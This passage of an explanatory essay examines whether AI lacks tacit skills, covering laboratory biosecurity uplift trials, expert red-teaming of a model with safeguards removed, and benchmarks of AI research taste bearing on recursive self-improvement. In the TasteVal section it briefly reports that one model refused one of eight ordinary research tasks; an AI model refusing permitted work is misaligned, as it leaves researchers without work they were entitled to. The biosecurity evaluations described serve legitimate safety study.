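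The participants' opinions fit both explanations. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to think the models helped them less, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some of the skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. If so, the chatbots were limited by their inability to demonstrate the skills rather than by their lack of hands, since videos have no hands either.

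### Newer models and longer practice

The models in the trial are now well over a year old. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR, says that four new frontier models appeared while it was running, and he proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, but he says finding people who can run one is harder than finding the money. In September 2026, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still cited the trial for the effect of AI on laboratory work, and called the evidence mixed.

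Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle badly worded questions much better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift, which is reasonable for the planning part of the work. But they are predicting how people will perform from tests of machines, and the last forecast made that way was badly wrong.

More practice could also change the result. Four hours of training is not much, and 40 percent of the AI users never sent a model a picture, which is an obvious way to ask whether something looks right. AI users were also further along when the eight weeks ended. In a longer trial, more AI users than others might have finished, or the others might equally have caught up. But within the AI group, people who used the models more did no better on the cell task than people who used them less.

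### People who already know some biology

The laboratory trials tested beginners, but the greater risk may come from people with training, who can ask precise questions, spot wrong answers and carry out good ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, on the other side of the debate, grants that AI may help experts diagnose problems, but says they would still have to test every solution in the laboratory.

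Her argument implies that AI will help trained people first, because they already have the skills that she says a machine can't pass on. If so, a trial with novices will show little uplift until long after AI has begun to help trained people. Trained people are far fewer than untrained ones, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on five cases in which people had used its Claude models for worrying biological research. The users were scientists, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a reminder that novices are not the only users who matter. But the company chose which cases to publish, so they are not a representative sample, and using a chatbot for risky research doesn't show that it helped the research progress.

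Measuring uplift for experts is difficult. The co-author writing for METR points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the research is new. Experts also differ from one another far more than novices do. A study could get around this variation by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing that expert's results on the two.

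As a cheaper kind of test, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw dangerous ideas out of its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards removed. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account. The experts used short, open-ended requests, as someone without specialised knowledge might. They concluded that the model "shows weakness" at producing such ideas and struggles to combine known biology into new threats. The finding is reassuring about new ideas, but the argument about laboratory skill concerns whether the model could help somebody carry out an old one, which this test did not measure.

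### Laboratories that need fewer hands

All these replies assume that a person does the work. The teaching argument would not apply to an automated laboratory, because nobody would have to learn to do what the machines do.

Robots are still much clumsier than people in unfamiliar surroundings, but people can arrange a laboratory to suit the machine. Autor called this environmental control when he compared Google's car to a train on invisible tracks. Drug companies already have robotic systems that work this way. Olvera writes that engineers can tune them over many rounds until they include the small judgements that experienced scientists make without thinking. For now, experts have to set up each new kind of work, so the skill has moved from the person who does the experiment to the person who prepares the machine.

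AI may be starting to take over that preparation too. In *LabApprentice* (November 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a robot and other instruments in a real laboratory, while researchers designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged the results. OpenAI has tested greater autonomy in simulation. According to the account that Turner quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra had to run a project of several weeks on harmless organisms, handling samples, recovering from mistakes and interpreting the data, with no help once it had started. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be a cause for concern.

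A simulation includes only the difficulties its designers thought of, so it is a poor test of the unusual-cases argument. This one also assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which a lone novice would lack. Interpreting messy results is another difficulty, and in November OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks to test how well models do it. The company notes that everyday laboratory work is full of failed experiments, unclear images and contradictory observations.

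Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI, could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer. But the owner of such a laboratory can refuse work. Olvera argues that no legitimate automated laboratory would carry out the most dangerous steps, though she adds in a footnote that this assumes proper regulation, which is not yet in place.

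## Does research judgement limit AI that does AI research?

AI researchers work almost entirely on computers, so an AI system can join them without the manual skill of a laboratory biologist. A system that did this research well could help to build a successor that might do it better still, a process called recursive self-improvement. Machines would then sooner learn whatever else they may be able to do, including the skills that robots lack. The process would slow down if machines still lacked some ability that the research needs, most likely a researcher's sense of what is worth trying.

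AI may already be speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Outsiders can't check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks.

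METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. After reading this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two months earlier, described agents carrying out well-defined tasks while people set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. If machines can't take over that judgement, the 2027 forecast is too early.

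### Who says that taste is beyond machines?

Researchers call this judgement research taste. *TastyBench*, a project that tried to measure it, defines it as the intuition and judgement that guide researchers when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. It covers strategic decisions about which problem to work on, such as whether to spend a year on models that learn from less data, and tactical decisions about how to work on it, such as which experiment to run tomorrow.

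Definite claims that machines can't acquire research taste are surprisingly hard to find. Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026) reports that some AI optimists and some critics consider taste a human trait that nobody can teach to a machine, but the article is about how slides and documents look. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote in 1910 that mathematical beauty is "felt rather than formulated". This is the premise of the no-rules argument, without its conclusion about machines.

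The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* gives a better reason, which is that the internet doesn't have many examples to learn from, or reliable signals of success, for questions such as which research to pursue. The blogger had always thought taste would be the hardest ability for AI to replace, but gave up that view after Anthropic compared next steps proposed by its models with those of human researchers in real research sessions. The model's proposal was judged better in 50 percent of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and in 60 percent for Claude Mythos. How much these results mean depends on who judged the proposals and whether they waited to see which step worked.

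People also say that researchers learn taste by apprenticeship, much as Polanyi said medical students learn diagnosis. A student proposes a project, her supervisor says it isn't worth the time, and after enough of these conversations she starts to see why. People may well learn it this way, but AlphaGo learned to judge a Go position without a teacher. It did, however, have the result of every game to learn from.

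Slow feedback is therefore the more serious obstacle. Reinforcement learning requires a signal showing which attempts succeeded, so it is hard to apply where success takes a long time to confirm, as with a new research direction. A researcher may wait years to find out whether she chose well, and she never finds out what the project she turned down would have produced. This is a version of the missing-data argument in which nobody could have recorded the signal, because it doesn't exist yet.

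### How TasteVal measures taste

The best test so far covers the tactical part. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, wrote eight tasks that resemble work at a leading AI company, such as choosing the text on which to train a language model. They wanted to measure taste separately from programming ability, so they split the work between two agents:

1. The researcher, either a model or a human expert, reads the problem and describes an experiment in words. It can't write or run any experiment code.
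2. The coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. Nobody tells it whether it is working for a person or a model.
3. The researcher reads the report and designs the next experiment.
4. The run ends after 40 hours of chip time, or after 120 hours in all. The researcher's best solution then gets a score on data that the researcher has never seen.

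Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results. The best attempt became the standard for that task.

The measure of taste is how much chip time a researcher needs. To compare two runs, Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of the weaker one and look up when the stronger one first reached it:

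compute multiplier = expert's chip time ÷ model's chip time, at that score

If the model takes 20 hours to match the expert's score at 40 hours, its multiplier is 2. A laboratory that used the model instead of the expert would get its results as if its chips ran twice as fast.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.03 | – |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
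| Best human expert | 1 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven tasks) | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

A multiplier of 2.3 means doing in about 17 hours what took the expert 40. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, but its result is almost the same when the experts are scored only on the other seven. An attempt cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human expert, including salary.

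The 2.3 is imprecise because it is a geometric mean of ratios that often differ between tasks by a factor of ten or a hundred. A model that was ten times as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another would score √(10 × 0.5), or about 2.2. The method also counts all 40 hours for the weaker run even if it stopped improving after 25, which can exaggerate a lead. Still, the low end of the range is above the best expert, so the claim that machines can't choose experiments as well as experts do has failed for problems of this kind.

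Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that, so models have become much quicker at reaching a good solution. Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than the figure for any one model, though it covers less than a year and only about three doublings. The quality of the final solutions, which they measured regardless of chip time, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of a speed-up.

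### What the eight tasks leave out

Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can tell which questions are worth asking, because they chose the problems themselves. They also gave every task a clear score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute, whereas researchers at the frontier often have to invent their own measure of progress and may pick a bad one.

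To test how much a clear score mattered, the researchers hid it on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the human experts could see the score. Still, a loss of about half is what we would expect if part of a researcher's taste is knowing what to measure. The two models lost similar proportions, so the results give no reason to think that progress is slower on tasks without a clear score.

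The transcripts show a clearer weakness, which is that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Two training runs of the same program give slightly different results by chance. The strongest human experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Any supervisor could explain the habit of checking for this variation, so it is a poor example of tacit skill, and the model's fault is probably easy to correct.

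To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 of the solutions by whether they followed a known recipe, combined known parts, changed a part, or contained a part that was new to the literature. None of the 540 contained a new part, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient runs. The human experts' solutions didn't contain a new part either, so this result doesn't show that machines lack originality. Of the experts' solutions, 20 percent followed a recipe, 72 percent combined known parts and 8 percent changed one. Evidently, either the tasks didn't call for invention or 40 hours was too short for it.

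The omissions matter most when people put the result into forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put it into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Their faster trend moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that improvements in taste alone would make progress self-reinforcing rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the strategic part of taste improves as fast as the tactical part they measured, which is the point in dispute.

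### Judgement without a score

Evidence on work that is hard to score comes mostly from METR. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on skills that matter for speeding up AI research. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the length of task leading models could complete in METR's original tests had doubled every four months, and that progress on tasks with checkable answers is still exponential. METR also gave the models more open-ended work, including designing new tests of AI systems, a job METR's own staff do.

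According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the tests designed by the models useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the same article reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That rating is hard to reconcile with the staff finding none of the tests useful, though perhaps a test can be competent without being one that METR would want to run. Either way, the models improved a good deal in a year at something close to choosing a research question.

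Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had seen this kind of weakness directly when Claude Mythos 5, working on an open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. METR (2026) wrote that its successor, Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step up on checkable tasks but probably couldn't fully automate AI research. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much.

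Some of the work still left to people is engineering rather than a matter of taste. Using OpenAI's figures for November, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The agents do well at watching over training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks in the software that runs finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that forecasts based on METR's test results overstate the length of real tasks that models complete reliably, by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Messy surroundings may explain as much of that gap as missing judgement does.

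Anthropic tested research judgement by itself with a benchmark called TASTE. For each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals, a model predicts which one experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the official answers 77 percent of the time, and models did worse. In the comments under *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their opinions and then revised them, while the models had no such chance. The reader also asked whether the researchers had agreed any better than chance before the discussion, and was told in a reply that they had not.

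That result is hard to reconcile with the view that taste is an instinct good researchers share. If experts agree only after talking, they had no common answer beforehand for a model to match. This fits Collins's idea of collective knowledge. An obvious next experiment is to let several models argue first.

Asking models to predict a paper's later success avoids relying on opinions about its quality. *TastyBench* ranked 200 papers from early 2024 by how fast they gained citations, to test whether models could tell which would do well. The results appeared as *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*. Citations are a rough measure of quality, since a fashionable paper may gain them faster than a good one.

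*The Tasteful Agent* (September 2026) also tested agents, at points in a long task where they had to choose between two ways forward. Giving models more time to reason did not help them choose better, and they reasoned longest where they were most often wrong. This is probably because the evidence that would settle the choice appears only later in the task. Neither people nor machines can make up for a missing result by thinking longer. In TasteVal, by contrast, where Opus 5.0 could test a hunch within hours, it seemed to do somewhat better when Jaffe and Sherburn made it think longer between experiments.

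### New ideas in mathematics and biology

Machines have had original ideas outside AI research. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution to a problem that had been open for decades. If a company wants to connect many towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link, the cheapest set of links that connects them all is called a minimum spanning tree. Their solution is a method that always finds this tree in time proportional to the number of possible links, without relying on chance.

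In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes researchers who wrote that the main ideas of their proof were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers verified the proof, simplified it and made it clear. Finding a new line of attack on a problem that had defeated experts for decades takes a lot of tactical taste, or something that does the same job. Anyone who still thinks a machine can only recombine what people have told it needs to explain this case.

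The model did not have to decide whether the problem mattered, though, because computer scientists had known for decades that it did. It also worked in a field where a proof is either right or wrong. An AI researcher with a new idea for training models has no proof to check and has to use computing time to find out whether the idea works.

In biology it is harder to say whose idea a discovery was. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which biologists use to edit genes. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate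 copying, and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

If Claude picked out the system by itself, it made the same choice as a team of specialists, which would be good evidence of taste. If Anthropic's staff pointed Claude to it, the choice reflects their taste, even though Claude did the work. Only a full record of what people told the agents could settle which happened. It was also too soon to say whether the enzymes were worth finding, because by early October nobody knew what they do.

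### Who steers at the AI companies?

The sceptics' best figure comes from Google DeepMind, which reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's own index of model capability had risen steadily, with no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company attributed the unusually good score of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment.

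The 88 percent is weaker evidence about judgement than it seems. It groups people who chose the whole direction of a project with people who fixed a line. The bank's typists got only the checks that the software couldn't read, but Google's engineers may steer the agents because the agents need it or because steering is their job. The steady index is better evidence because it measures results.

A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Things may have changed since the October report, or he may have meant faster releases rather than a faster rise in the index. He also has a commercial reason to make the claim. The measured index deserves more weight than a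 remark in an interview, but it covers only one company, and METR's estimate for Anthropic conflicts with it.

The two are easier to compare with some arithmetic. Suppose that a share h of a research project consists of decisions that only people can make, at their usual speed, and that AI makes everything else s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If the important choices take people a fifth of a project's original time and AI makes the rest ten times as fast, the project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the rest took no time, the project would go only five times as fast. A doubling like the one METR estimates is therefore possible while people still make all the important choices, as long as those choices take less than half the original time.

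So human judgement can limit how far AI speeds up research without preventing a large speed-up. The formula leaves out the chip time wasted when poor taste leads to bad choices. A company with more agents than good ideas would run many more experiments and learn little from most of them.

### When can a machine learn taste from examples?

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's judgement is tacit. They collected 2.8 million texts, including research papers, proofs, computer code and jokes, along with a record of how people had received them. For papers, that meant whether reviewers accepted them, whether they won prizes and how often others cited them. They then tried to predict these verdicts in three ways:

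- *Checks.* A program tests something definite, such as how many of its tests a piece of code passes.
- *Stated criteria.* A language model also scores the text on criteria that somebody can put into words, such as whether a paper compares its method with the right alternatives.
- *Examples.* A model trains on the texts and the verdicts themselves, and can pick up whatever distinguishes the winners.

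If the third way predicts better than the second, the verdicts depend on something the criteria miss. Turing would have objected that perhaps nobody has found the right criteria yet. Spangher and colleagues therefore estimated what undiscovered criteria would add, with a method like the one ecologists use to count fish. If a new search turns up mostly criteria that earlier searches had found, few are left to find, just as few fish are left to catch when new nets bring up mostly tagged ones.

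In every field, criteria in words missed some of the predictable part of people's preferences. They captured at least 85 percent of it in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 percent in peer review, humour and fiction. The gap tended to be wider where more people took part in the judgement, which Spangher and colleagues connect with Collins's idea of collective knowledge. They add that they haven't shown the gap to be tacit knowledge in his sense.

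They suggest that people should keep making some of these judgements, and that AI may never surpass them in the most tacit fields. Their experiment is an odd basis for that advice, because they could measure the gap only after a machine had learned from examples what nobody could put into words. The gap is a problem for the many developers who now train models with written criteria, but the no-rules argument fails here as it did for handwriting.

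The machine learned to predict what reviewers and readers liked, but reviewers can be wrong about which research will matter. A model trained on their judgements would repeat their mistakes. AlphaGo avoided this problem by learning from the results of games.

Tactical taste in AI research can be learned in the same way, because an experiment on a small model gives a result in hours and a company can run thousands of them. Jaffe and Sherburn note that the leading companies may not have started training models for it directly. Strategic taste offers far fewer results to learn from, because a field makes only a handful of large bets in a decade and usually nobody checks what the rejected ones would have yielded. The missing-data argument has held so far for choosing which problems to work on, though none of its supporters has said what a machine would have to do to prove it wrong.

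A company could supply some of the missing results by having cheap AI agents pursue the projects its researchers turned down and recording which ones worked. That would give a model the results of both accepted and rejected projects, which no human apprentice gets. But a method that works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one, and no company can afford to try every rejected idea at full scale.
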